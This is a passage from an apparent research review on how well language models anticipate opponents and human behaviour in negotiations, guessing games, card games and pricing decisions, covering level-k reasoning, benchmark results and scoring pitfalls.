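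Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the maximum possible gain from trade each group achieved. Groups without AI in an earlier study achieved 53.7%. Access to the adviser added 0.6 percentage points and access to the coach added 2.6, but neither increase is distinguishable from zero. Access to the delegate added 8.4 points. Zhu and colleagues call this increase significant in their abstract, but it is not significant after their correction for three comparisons (*p* = 0.10). Participants nevertheless preferred the adviser, which 44% would choose for another game, compared with 19% for the delegate.

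The researchers blame a "human filter". In adviser games, players asked for a recommended offer only 55% of the time, and they changed 29% of the recommendations they received, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck to their first decision 96% of the time, even if the coach disagreed. Players also had little time, since each proposal turn lasted 60 seconds and the model took more than ten seconds to respond.

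However, the filter doesn't explain the results very well. Offers made with the model's help led to about as many trades in adviser games (158) as in delegate games (160), and those trades were worth about as much to the two traders combined (an average of 3.20 points in adviser games and 3.29 in delegate games). The main difference was in the offers people made on their own, which were worth 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. People may have learned from the delegate's offers, or the better negotiators may have chosen to make their own offers when the alternative was to give up control.

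In adviser games, accepted offers made with the model's help were worth more than accepted offers people made alone, so the model probably helped people find better trades. But this doesn't show that the model helped by predicting the other players better, because a trade can be worth more just because it is larger, and the comparison leaves out offers that the others refused. Comparing how often other players accepted the model's offers and people's own offers of a similar size would be more informative.

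The model's performance before the experiment also doesn't show how well it predicts people. Zhu and colleagues describe the model as superhuman because it achieved 59.5% of the possible gains, but it did so in games where all three players were models.

### A model that hears both sides

An adviser who works for one side has to guess what the other side wants. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested a neutral model that could ask both sides. In January 2026, the researchers had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain between a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake and the owner of a small business. In half of the experiment, after the two had reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each of them in private and proposed a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted.

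Agreeing on the price first gives people a reason to be open about their other needs. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide this until the price is settled, because the seller could hold out for more. After that, she can safely reveal her deadline, and may learn that the seller also wants a quick sale.

Both sides accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 pairs and fell in the other two. Almost all the changes were additions, such as a payment date or a split of the transfer fees, which few of the original agreements had included. People who went through this process rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who only negotiated with each other.

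Real people accepted these proposals, so the model was good at writing proposals that both sides would agree to. But it had just asked both sides what they wanted, so it could predict their responses much more easily than an ordinary adviser could. Many of the added terms would also suit almost any sale of a web domain, and many pairs might have accepted the same standard list of terms without being interviewed.

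The satisfaction scores are weaker evidence, because the comparison group had no conversation after the negotiation. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the attention, or from hearing that the new deal was good for everyone. They also had no objective score for the agreements. The experiment therefore shows that a model can help two people improve a deal when both confide in it, but not that it can tell one of them what the other will do.

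### Predicting success without an opponent

Advice might still improve people's judgement about how a plan will turn out, even if it helps little in a game. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, an experiment published in *Strategy Science*, tested this with 348 people who had made business strategy decisions at work. They watched pitch videos for two startups that had sought money on Kickstarter, listed the pros and cons of each, and picked the one they thought would be more successful. The startup that had succeeded sold a water filter bottle, and the one that had failed sold a charging and storage device for power sockets. Some participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had a time limit.

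| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% correct | 66% correct |
| Time limit | 54% correct | 65% correct |

Neither difference between the columns is statistically significant. But with a time limit, the data are compatible with anything from a small loss of accuracy to a gain of about 25 percentage points, so the experiment does not rule out a useful effect. It also used only one pair of startups, so a participant who happened to like water bottles would have got the answer right.

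The chatbot changed how people thought about the choice. Without a time limit, those who used it covered an average of 9.4 categories of pros and cons across the two startups, compared with 4.1 for those who didn't. The share of their points about topics other than customers, marketing and market size rose from 17% to 42%. These other topics included costs, imitation by competitors and industry structure, so people who used the chatbot were more likely to mention competitors or the conditions competitors face, which managers often neglect. But they also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their lists, and their predictions were not detectably better.

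The chatbot had little chance to make predictions about competitors because its instructions limited it to information from the videos. The task didn't require such predictions either, since participants were choosing between two campaigns that had already ended and their choice couldn't cause a rival to respond.

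## Can models work out another player's best response in a game?

In the advice experiments, people ignored or changed much of what the models told them, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models could predict an opponent. Games are a more direct test because the model usually plays for itself, with the rules and payoffs in its prompt, and researchers can compare its move with the best response. If a model keeps failing under these conditions, it has a capability limit, but one that succeeds could still give poor advice, since users rarely describe their situation so fully.

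### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the best-known test, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random picks average about 50, so a player who expects the others to pick at random should choose 33, which is two thirds of 50. A player who expects everyone else to choose 33 should choose 22. Repeating this reasoning gives 15, then 10, and so on towards 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

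Level-k reasoning is a model of limited foresight that classifies players by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and each higher level best-responds to the level below. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula, in which a level-*k* player chooses *γ*<sup>*k*</sup>*s*<sub>0</sub>, where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the average choice of level-0 players and *γ* is the multiplier. In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. Someone who thinks half of the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of about 42, and so chooses 28 instead of 22.

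People reason roughly like this. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives the example of a level-1 player who expects the others to choose 50 to 55 and so suggests 35. A level-2 player expects others to make that calculation too, and chooses a lower number.

Few people reason much further than this. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that first-round guesses cluster near 37. Two thirds of 37 is about 25, so a player who chooses the equilibrium answer of 0 loses to anyone who chose a number from 1 to 49. Choosing 10, which takes four steps of reasoning, is no better than choosing 40. To win, a player has to think slightly further ahead than the others, so an adviser who assumes everyone is perfectly rational will recommend too low a number.

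Models seem to make a milder version of this mistake. Teo cites a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues in which models guessed around 18. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compared 20 models including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best models won 17% of their guessing games. An average player in a group of six would win about as often, so how good this result is depends on the size of the groups. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 95.6% of the economics contest questions correctly, so ignorance of economics is unlikely to explain their weakness in the guessing game.

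### From a conjecture to a choice

A model can guess badly because it makes a wrong prediction about the other players or because it responds poorly to a reasonable one. To distinguish these errors, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separated the model's prediction, its evaluation of each possible action given that prediction, and its final choice. They measured best-response regret, which is the expected payoff of the model's best action minus that of the action it chose.

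In the price-cut example, an owner who is certain that the rival will match the cut expects $400 a month from keeping his price and $330 from cutting it. If he cuts anyway, his regret is $70. An owner who cuts because he is certain that the rival will do nothing has no regret, even if his prediction is naive. Low regret is therefore evidence that an owner reasons consistently from his prediction, but not that the prediction is right.

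The researchers tested eight models from 2025 as players in three games:

- A guessing game with 11 players, a multiplier of 0.9 and a range from 1,250 to 8,761, so that memorised answers like 33 and 22 were useless.
- A money request game, in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more.
- A table of payoffs with six actions for each player and no story, to rule out memory of well-known games.

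When the prompt stated how deeply the opponent reasoned, most models could find the best response, even to quite sophisticated opponents. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1 did clearly better than the others. Many mistakes in the guessing game were arithmetic errors, so a calculator would help these models more than better insight into their opponents would. Accepting answers within 10% of the correct number instead of 5% often improved scores considerably.

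When the models could choose how many levels to reason through, most stopped at level 3 or 4, although they could go further. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated the level-4 answer of 3,285, then returned to the level-3 answer of 3,650 because it expected most players to take only one to three steps. With its thinking mode on, it calculated beyond the level of its final answer in 37% of runs, compared with 21% for o3. These models were apparently adjusting to the players they expected to face.

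They also adjusted to descriptions of their opponents. In the ordinary game with two thirds and a range from 0 to 100, seven of the eight models most often chose the level-2 or level-3 answer against humans. The level-2 answer, 22, is close to the 25 that would beat typical human players. All eight chose 0 against copies of themselves, and five did so against an unspecified language model. But the game is famous, so the models' training data may have included accounts of how people play it, and these results don't show whether the models can predict people in less familiar situations.

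The money request game was harder because its best responses form a cycle. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, where the best reply is to go back to 20. In equilibrium, players choose at random, requesting 20 with a probability of 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. Each of these requests then earns 20 shekels on average.

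Models stopped following the chain in this game. Some named the equilibrium and picked a number from the right range, but picked nearly the same number every time. Others used a rule of thumb, such as taking the highest or lowest number. Increasing the randomness of the models' output made little difference. Always asking for 15 loses nothing against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, but an opponent who notices the habit can ask for 14 and collect 34 shekels, leaving the model with 15. An adviser with the same habit would make its users predictable, for example when they bid repeatedly against the same competitor.

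### Inferring how the other side thinks

Players in real games aren't told how deeply their opponents reason. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, compared models that received a description of the opponent's reasoning with models that had to infer it from the opponent's past moves.

Many games can't show how many steps of reasoning a player used, because different depths lead to the same move. Suppose two players divide ten items, and each player's best response is to claim everything the other leaves. If a level-0 player claims three, a level-1 player responds by claiming seven, and a level-2 player responds to that by claiming three again. Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed four games in which each depth, up to nine or ten steps, leads to a different move.

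In one of these games, five players sit in a ring, and each chooses a number from 1 to 20 and earns that amount. A player gets a bonus of 10 for choosing exactly 3 less than his left neighbour, and a bonus of 3 for choosing exactly 7 more than his right neighbour. Starting from 20, the successive best responses are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. The jump from 11 to 18 makes it harder to get the right answers by continuing a pattern.

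The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B as players. When told how many steps the opponent reasoned, the models remained accurate through many steps of reasoning. When given a record of 30 past moves, including some random errors by the opponent, their accuracy fell sharply in some games and less in others. They usually erred by reasoning for the wrong number of steps and seldom miscalculated a best response. Models did substantially better when they wrote explicitly about what the opponent was thinking.

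This is a problem for models that give advice, because an adviser is usually in the harder position. The shop owner may know what the rival charged over the past two years, but he can't tell the model how many steps ahead the rival thinks.

Teo found a related weakness in small versions of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models. In a ten-round game about contributing to a shared fund, people start by giving about half of their money and gradually give less. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and the models didn't cut them in the final round even when the prompt identified it. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of reasoning that fits the type of game and stick to it. Larger models probably do better, since Teo notes that the 25 models in Affonso's study switched to defecting in the last round.

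Researchers have also tried to estimate a model's depth from its choices alone, but the estimates are hard to interpret. Jia, Yuan and colleagues tested 22 models on 13 games in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, a 2025 conference paper. OpenAI's o1 had an estimated depth of 4.7 in a competitive game and 0.1 in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This gap probably doesn't reflect a difference in its ability to reason. Every player at level 1 or above defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the method gives a low score to a model that understands the game but chooses to cooperate. The researchers also found that longer chains of reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions.

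Payoffs are also an unreliable measure of how well a player anticipates its opponent, because a player can anticipate perfectly and still earn less if the game favours the other side. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one player chooses at random and the other correctly predicts this and makes the best response. The random player earns 3 on average, and the other earns 0.5.

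### New games and late-2026 models

The most recent evidence comes from *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), which uses a program to generate new betting games. The games have two players and hidden cards, and are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In one of them, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight and can peek at one of the opponent's cards at the risk of paying a chip. Later, the players may have to choose at the same time between "Press", "Hold" and "Bluff". A model can't have memorised the solution to a game that didn't exist when it was trained, although it can use what it knows about poker.

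The researchers selected 50 varied games and had twelve models play 40,412 matches against one another. Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. GPT-6 Astra won 0.72 more chips per game than the average model in the tournament. GPT-5.4 (0.64), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both 0.63) were too close behind for their order to be certain. Claude Fable 5.1 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied at 0.45. The September models' scores are less certain because each played only three to five opponents.

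Llama 3.3 70B came last by a wide margin, 2.56 chips below the average. The same model advised sellers in Hillenbrand and colleagues' pricing experiment.

The researchers solved 27 of the games exactly. Ten models played these games against an opponent that followed the equilibrium strategy. The five strongest models broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a move as good as the best available one in 99.1% of its decisions.

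These results are strong evidence that the best models can calculate good moves in unfamiliar games, but weaker evidence that they can predict a particular opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy and plays each role equally often can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so the player doesn't need to know anything about the opponent. The equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee this in the guessing game or in a price war, where both shops can lose money.

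To test responses to particular opponents, Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write complete strategies for 20 of the games, which a computer then followed exactly. In some matches, the player's instructions included the opponent's whole strategy. Disclosing it was worth 0.72 chips per game on average, as much as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and an average model. For five of the solved games, the researchers also scored each player from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best:

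| Player | Opponent's strategy hidden | Opponent's strategy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded almost perfectly once they knew the other player's strategy (scores slightly above 1 are sampling error). Llama did no better with this information than without it, which suggests that it lacks the ability to work out a best response. The stronger models' difficulty was again in guessing the strategy. They had little evidence to use, though, because each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones.

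All four models tested at both low and high reasoning effort won slightly more chips at the high setting. The gains ranged from 0.06 chips per game for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant.

The researchers also used another model to rate 9,778 written explanations of moves. Models earned more when they reasoned about their own hidden cards in games where those mattered most, and when they planned ahead in games that rewarded planning. They did not earn more when they reasoned about the opponent in games where the opponent's identity mattered. Their reasoning about opponents may have been poor, or a single deal may have given them too little evidence for even good reasoning to help.

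The ranking was similar in six other new games, including a market and a negotiation. Its correlation with the models' results across these games combined was 0.95. Skill at the card games therefore carries over to some situations that look more like business, at least when the rules spell out every possible move.

### Recall or calculation?

Older tests relied on games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose solutions appear in many textbooks. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model still succeeds without the names and stories. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, zero-sum games as tables of random numbers and asked for equilibrium strategies. They counted the best of the model's four attempts at each table.

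The model relied on recall. It solved every textbook game but only 34% of the anonymous games with two actions per player, 18% of those with three and 2% of those with five. In the two-action games, simply choosing the action with the best worst case succeeded 72% of the time. Showing the model three solved examples lowered its score in these games from 34% to 10%, perhaps because it copied the examples instead of calculating.

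The second pattern appeared after the researchers trained the model further on correct solutions. The training games had only two or three actions per player, but the model then solved 61% of the games with five actions and 32% of those with seven. So a model that had relied on recall could learn to calculate approximate solutions.

Third, the trained model's performance collapsed in larger games. It solved only 7% of games with twelve actions per player. But it solved 95% of three-action games that the researchers had expanded to the same table size by adding actions no sensible player would choose, so the size of the table was not the main problem. Nie and colleagues call the collapse an output-interface failure, but their evidence leaves open whether the model struggled to write out a long, structured answer or to solve the harder game.

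The largest models played well in the newly generated betting games, so these percentages don't apply to them. But recall can mislead larger models too if a familiar-looking situation differs in one important detail. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2026 study by Georgousis and colleagues in which models kept playing the textbook strategy after the researchers changed the payoffs. Similarly, a model that remembers that rivals match price cuts could wrongly expect a rival with high costs to do so.

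### When the score is wrong

Some published results about strategic reasoning come from faulty software. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined their March 2026 study of 1,855 games between seven models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. They withdrew several of its main findings.

The study limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Reasoning models often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. The software then filled in a fixed move without reporting an error. In a bluffing game, this happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 turns and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the software recorded an empty answer as defection. In an auction, it substituted the equilibrium bid, so a model that hadn't answered appeared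 to play perfectly.

The study also compared the models with the wrong equilibrium bluffing rate. In the bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. The original paper reported that players with a secret number of 3 or less bluff 34% of the time in equilibrium, and that the models approached this rate. The correct rate is two thirds, because the 34% figure came from a simplified version of the game with different payoffs.

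The models' bluffing rate had seemed to approach 34% only because the software's substitute moves, which never bluffed, pulled down the average. In the valid answers, the rate was between 48% and 64%, depending on the stage of the game. The substitute moves also distorted the scores of models that had answered properly. Some of their ratings rose by up to 176 points because they had beaten opponents whose moves came from the software.

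Other benchmarks can have the same problems, and a short answer limit is especially misleading because it penalises the models that reason most. Readers should check how many answers were valid, and what the software did with the rest, before trusting a low score. Shadarevian and colleagues report that at most 0.33% of moves were random replacements for unreadable answers. Nie and colleagues don't treat a second model's near-zero score as evidence about its reasoning, because only 8% of its answers were valid. Readers should also check that the target equilibrium is correct for the exact rules in the prompt.

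Even when a model gives valid answers, the wording of the prompt can change the result. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in plain or academic terms instead of as a story, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. A baseline that assumed each language model bluffed at its own fixed rate predicted its choices at least as well as any game-theoretic model they tried. Some of what looks like strategic calculation may therefore be habit. The effect of wording matters for advice because users describe their problems in many ways.

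### Reacting to a move and provoking one

Replying well to a move is easier than choosing a move by anticipating the reply. Advice about a plan requires anticipating the reply, since the user moves first and the rival responds. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested both skills in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a word game called Competitive Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it in conversation. The defender wins by working out the word and announcing it first.

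OpenAI's o3 won fairly often as the defender but struggled as the attacker. The researchers conclude that it was good at interpreting what the other player had said and weak at predicting and influencing what the player would say next. This is plausible, but the game may explain part of the difference. If defending is easier than attacking, a model equally skilled in both roles will still do better as the defender. Comparing o3 with other attackers facing the same defenders would be more informative. o3 is also a 2025 model, and newer ones may attack better.

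Wang and colleagues think that ordinary training contributes to the weakness. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a reward. When two copies learn by playing each other, the standard method improves each one on the static assumption that the other will stay the same.

Their alternative, Foresight Policy Optimization, adds a correction to each update. In simplified form, the correction is

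*η* × (effect of the other player's change on one's own result) × (effect of one's own change on the other player's learning).

The number *η* sets how much weight the correction gets. The correction discourages changes in the model's play that would lead the other player to adapt in ways that hurt the model, and encourages changes that would lead to helpful adaptations. Calculating the correction exactly would take too much computation for a large model, so the method approximates it.

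The researchers trained two small models on Competitive Taboo and a cooperative game about identifying objects, then tested them on seven other games. Llama-3-8B's average score rose from about 52 out of 100 to 56.7 with standard reinforcement learning and 60.1 with the new method. For Qwen3-14B, the paper gives a starting average of 51.5, but the seven scores it lists average 57.7. The model averaged 62.1 after standard training and 64.3 with the new method. The foresight correction therefore added only two to three points. The tests were all games, so it is unclear whether the training would also improve advice.

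### Watching other players

An adviser is closer to an observer than to a player, because it has to understand an interaction between other people. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, had models watch 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and name the strategy of each player from a list of 19. The model could look back over as many as 50 rounds. The table gives the share of rounds in which it named both strategies correctly:

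| Observer | One player always chose paper, the other favoured rock | Both players mixed their moves in fixed proportions | One player reacted to the other's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.5% | 41.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.5% | 0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models' explanations suggest that they failed in the last case because they mostly counted how often each player chose rock, paper or scissors and looked for the closest match on the list. This works for players who ignore each other, but recognising a player who reacts requires comparing each move with the opponent's previous one. Many of the managers in Montgomery and colleagues' interviews similarly overlooked how others react.

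This small demonstration used older models and one match-up of each kind. The scoring was strict, because a model had to name both strategies correctly and some on the list were very similar. The near-zero scores are a reason to test newer models in this role, but they aren't good evidence of how those models would do.

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing advice itself. They had six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, play 15 games. In some cases, the player first put two rounds of questions to an adviser, which was another copy of the same model. Without advice, the players' estimated level of reasoning was around 1. After talking to the adviser, it fell for five of the six models, including from 1.1 to 0.6 for GPT-4o. A record of earlier rounds raised the estimate for all six.

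The advisers may have encouraged shallower thinking, or they may have encouraged cooperation, which counts as a lower level in a Prisoner's Dilemma even if both players benefit from it. Scoring the advisers' predictions of the opponent's next move separately from the players' choices would help decide between these explanations.

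## Do models predict how real people will respond?

Finding the best reply to a perfect opponent is of limited use if the user's rival makes mistakes. Real rivals calculate imperfectly but don't act at random, so an adviser can go wrong by expecting too much calculation from them or too little.

### What a wrong prediction costs

In the price-cut example, the owner earns $400 a month by keeping the current price, $450 by cutting it if the rival doesn't follow, and $330 if the rival matches the cut.

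| What the rival would do | What the adviser expects | Advice | Monthly cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Hold | Cut the price | $70 |
| Hold | Match | Keep the price | $50 |

The owner will probably notice the first error, because profits fall. The second is harder to discover, because an owner who doesn't cut the price won't learn that the rival would have kept its own price the same.

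An adviser that overestimates the rival's rationality can predict a price match that doesn't happen or fail to predict one that does. If the rival's unit cost is $6, its best response is to match, so the adviser will expect a match even from an owner who never checks other shops' prices. If the unit cost is $8, the rival would earn $120 by holding and $110 by matching, so the adviser will expect it to hold. But an owner who resents losing customers might give up $10 a month to get even.

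Some prediction errors don't change the advice. Cutting the price is the better choice when the chance of a match is below 42%. If the true chance is 30%, cutting earns $414 on average. An adviser who estimates 10% and one who estimates 50% are both wrong by 20 percentage points, but only the second wrongly recommends keeping the price.

### How researchers score predictions

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of individual choices that a model predicts correctly. Suppose 100 similar rivals face the same price cut and 30 of them match it. A model that always predicts that a rival will keep its price is right 70% of the time, and nobody could do better without knowing more about each rival. But an owner who needs to know how likely a rival is to match the cut can't learn that from the model's predictions.

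Measures of fit compare the predicted distribution of choices with the real one. Here, a prediction of 30% would fit perfectly. Researchers often report the squared difference between the predicted and real shares, or the probability the model gave to the choices people made.

A model is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. For example, about 30% of the rivals it gives a 30% chance of matching should match. But calibration isn't enough. If 30 of 100 rivals match, a model that gave every rival a 30% chance would be perfectly calibrated, even if it couldn't tell a low-cost rival from a high-cost one.

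Many studies instead report a correlation, which measures whether the predictions rise and fall with people's choices. A high correlation can be misleading when the predictions are used for advice. If a model always overstated the chance that a rival would match a price cut by 25 points, its predictions would correlate perfectly with the real chances, but its advice would lead many owners to reject profitable price cuts.

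### Do models expect too much rationality?

The best-known evidence that models overestimate people's rationality comes from a study with no opponent. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, first released in 2024, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict people's choices in thousands of pairs of gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead.

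When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned in writing, its correlation with human choices rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, but its squared error also rose, from 0.137 to 0.160. The error probably rose partly because the model's answers became all-or-nothing, while people facing the same gamble often disagree.

Liu and colleagues also had models infer what people wanted from the choices they made. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, who also tend to assume that others act rationally. A user may therefore find a model's overly rational account of a rival convincing.

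More capable models don't necessarily predict people better. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models were consistently more rational when making their own choices than models that don't reason first, which is a disadvantage if a model predicts people by imagining itself in their place. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), the small GPT-4.1-Nano simulated computer users better than the full GPT-4.1 did, and extended reasoning didn't improve GPT-5's simulations.

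### Guessing games give a mixed answer

In games, it is harder to prove that models overestimate people's rationality. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play in place of a participant in 16 earlier guessing-game experiments. Some of these experiments set the target at half the average instead of two thirds. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often played "too smart" and lost.

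The models usually guessed lower than people. The winning number is also lower than people's average guess, so the models' guesses should be compared with the winning number. The table makes this comparison for four of the experiments, using the average of each model's 50 guesses.

| Human players and target | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
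|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audiences, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

In 9 of these 20 cases, the model's average guess was above the winning number, so it underestimated how much reasoning people would do. Only Llama's average guess was too low in every case. GPT-4o's guesses were nearly the same for students and game theorists, although the winning number for game theorists was half that for students.

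The prompt also described each model as having the same skills and education as its opponents. A model that took this literally may have been imitating a student instead of trying to beat one. GPT-4o's guess of 22 in the second row is too far below the students' average of 36.7 to be a good imitation, but it is a good guess to play against them.

A model can also match the human average for the wrong reason. In the same experiment, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) guessed 42.5 on average, the 70-billion model 34.1, and the 405-billion model 17.7. The 70-billion model came closest to the students, but probably because it reasoned less than the largest model, not because it understood students better. Such differences between models may explain why *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found that its simulated players reasoned less deeply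 than people.

Most recent models at least predict that people will reason less than machines. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models on a game in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the average of all guesses. Of these, 21 guessed clearly lower against other AI models (median 0) than against humans (median 20). A guess of 20 is right if people average 30, which is within the range of the student groups above.

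People make a similar distinction. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) paid 72 students to play the game in groups of three. The students guessed 29 on average against other students, and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. They overestimated the chatbots, because the 2023 versions in the experiment both chose 50. The mistake did them little harm, since any number below 50 would have beaten both chatbots.

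### A better player is a worse stand-in

A model that plays better than people may be less useful for predicting them if it bases its predictions on what it would do itself. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs with patterns an attentive player could exploit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they detected the patterns sooner. The smaller GPT OSS 120B got worse as the games went on.

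The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to find short programs that predicted each player's next move. The program for people only counted how often the opponent had chosen each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracked which move the opponent tended to make after each previous move. These programs may not show how people or models decide. But the program for people predicted the models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people's moves less well than the program for people did. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that frontier models are not proxies for human behaviour.

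Models do better than people against some opponents and worse against others. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six older models at rock-paper-scissors against two rule-based programs. The first program repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its last one. On average, models finished 4.5 wins ahead of this program, and people finished 2.0 ahead. The second program repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one beats. People finished an average of 6.4 wins ahead of this program, and models finished 6.4 behind.

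A model that chooses much as people do may still reach its choices differently. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four open models play 144 two-player games with two actions per player. Three of the models showed about the same estimated depth of reasoning as people, around level 1, while the reasoning model GPT-OSS was near level 2. But those three models were about twice as sensitive as people to an action's payoff against an opponent choosing at random.

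The researchers also used a simple classifier to analyse the models' internal activity. It could identify which action a model's own payoffs favoured, but did no better than chance at identifying which action the opponent's payoffs favoured. The models may have stored information about the opponent's payoffs in a form that the classifier couldn't detect. If they didn't store it, they were mostly ignoring what the opponent wanted.

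### Does training for approval hurt prediction?

Companies first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further to give answers that people approve of, a step often called alignment. Most assistants that people ask for advice have been aligned. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their aligned versions. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation, rather than playing the games themselves.

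The base model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's decisions than the aligned model's in 213 of 235 comparisons. Telling the models to predict what a human would do, or to imagine a selfish or emotional person, did not remove this advantage. But the aligned models predicted better when there was no history to learn from: in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries.

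Shapira and colleagues think evaluators reward cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, which teaches models to expect behaviour that people endorse. But people also bluff and retaliate in repeated games. If this explanation is right, an assistant may predict a rival's response to a first price cut reasonably well, but do worse in the middle of a price war.

The one-shot results fit less well with the idea that models expect people to be too rational. People's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, compared with 0.41 for the aligned models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. The aligned models may have predicted people's choices better than the base models because their predictions were closer to equilibrium.

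All the models in this study were open, because companies rarely release the base versions of their best ones. The researchers read each prediction from the probabilities of the possible answers, without letting the model reason first. Because they scored predictions by correlation, a base model could have won and still badly overestimated how often people accept an offer.

### Teaching models how people decide

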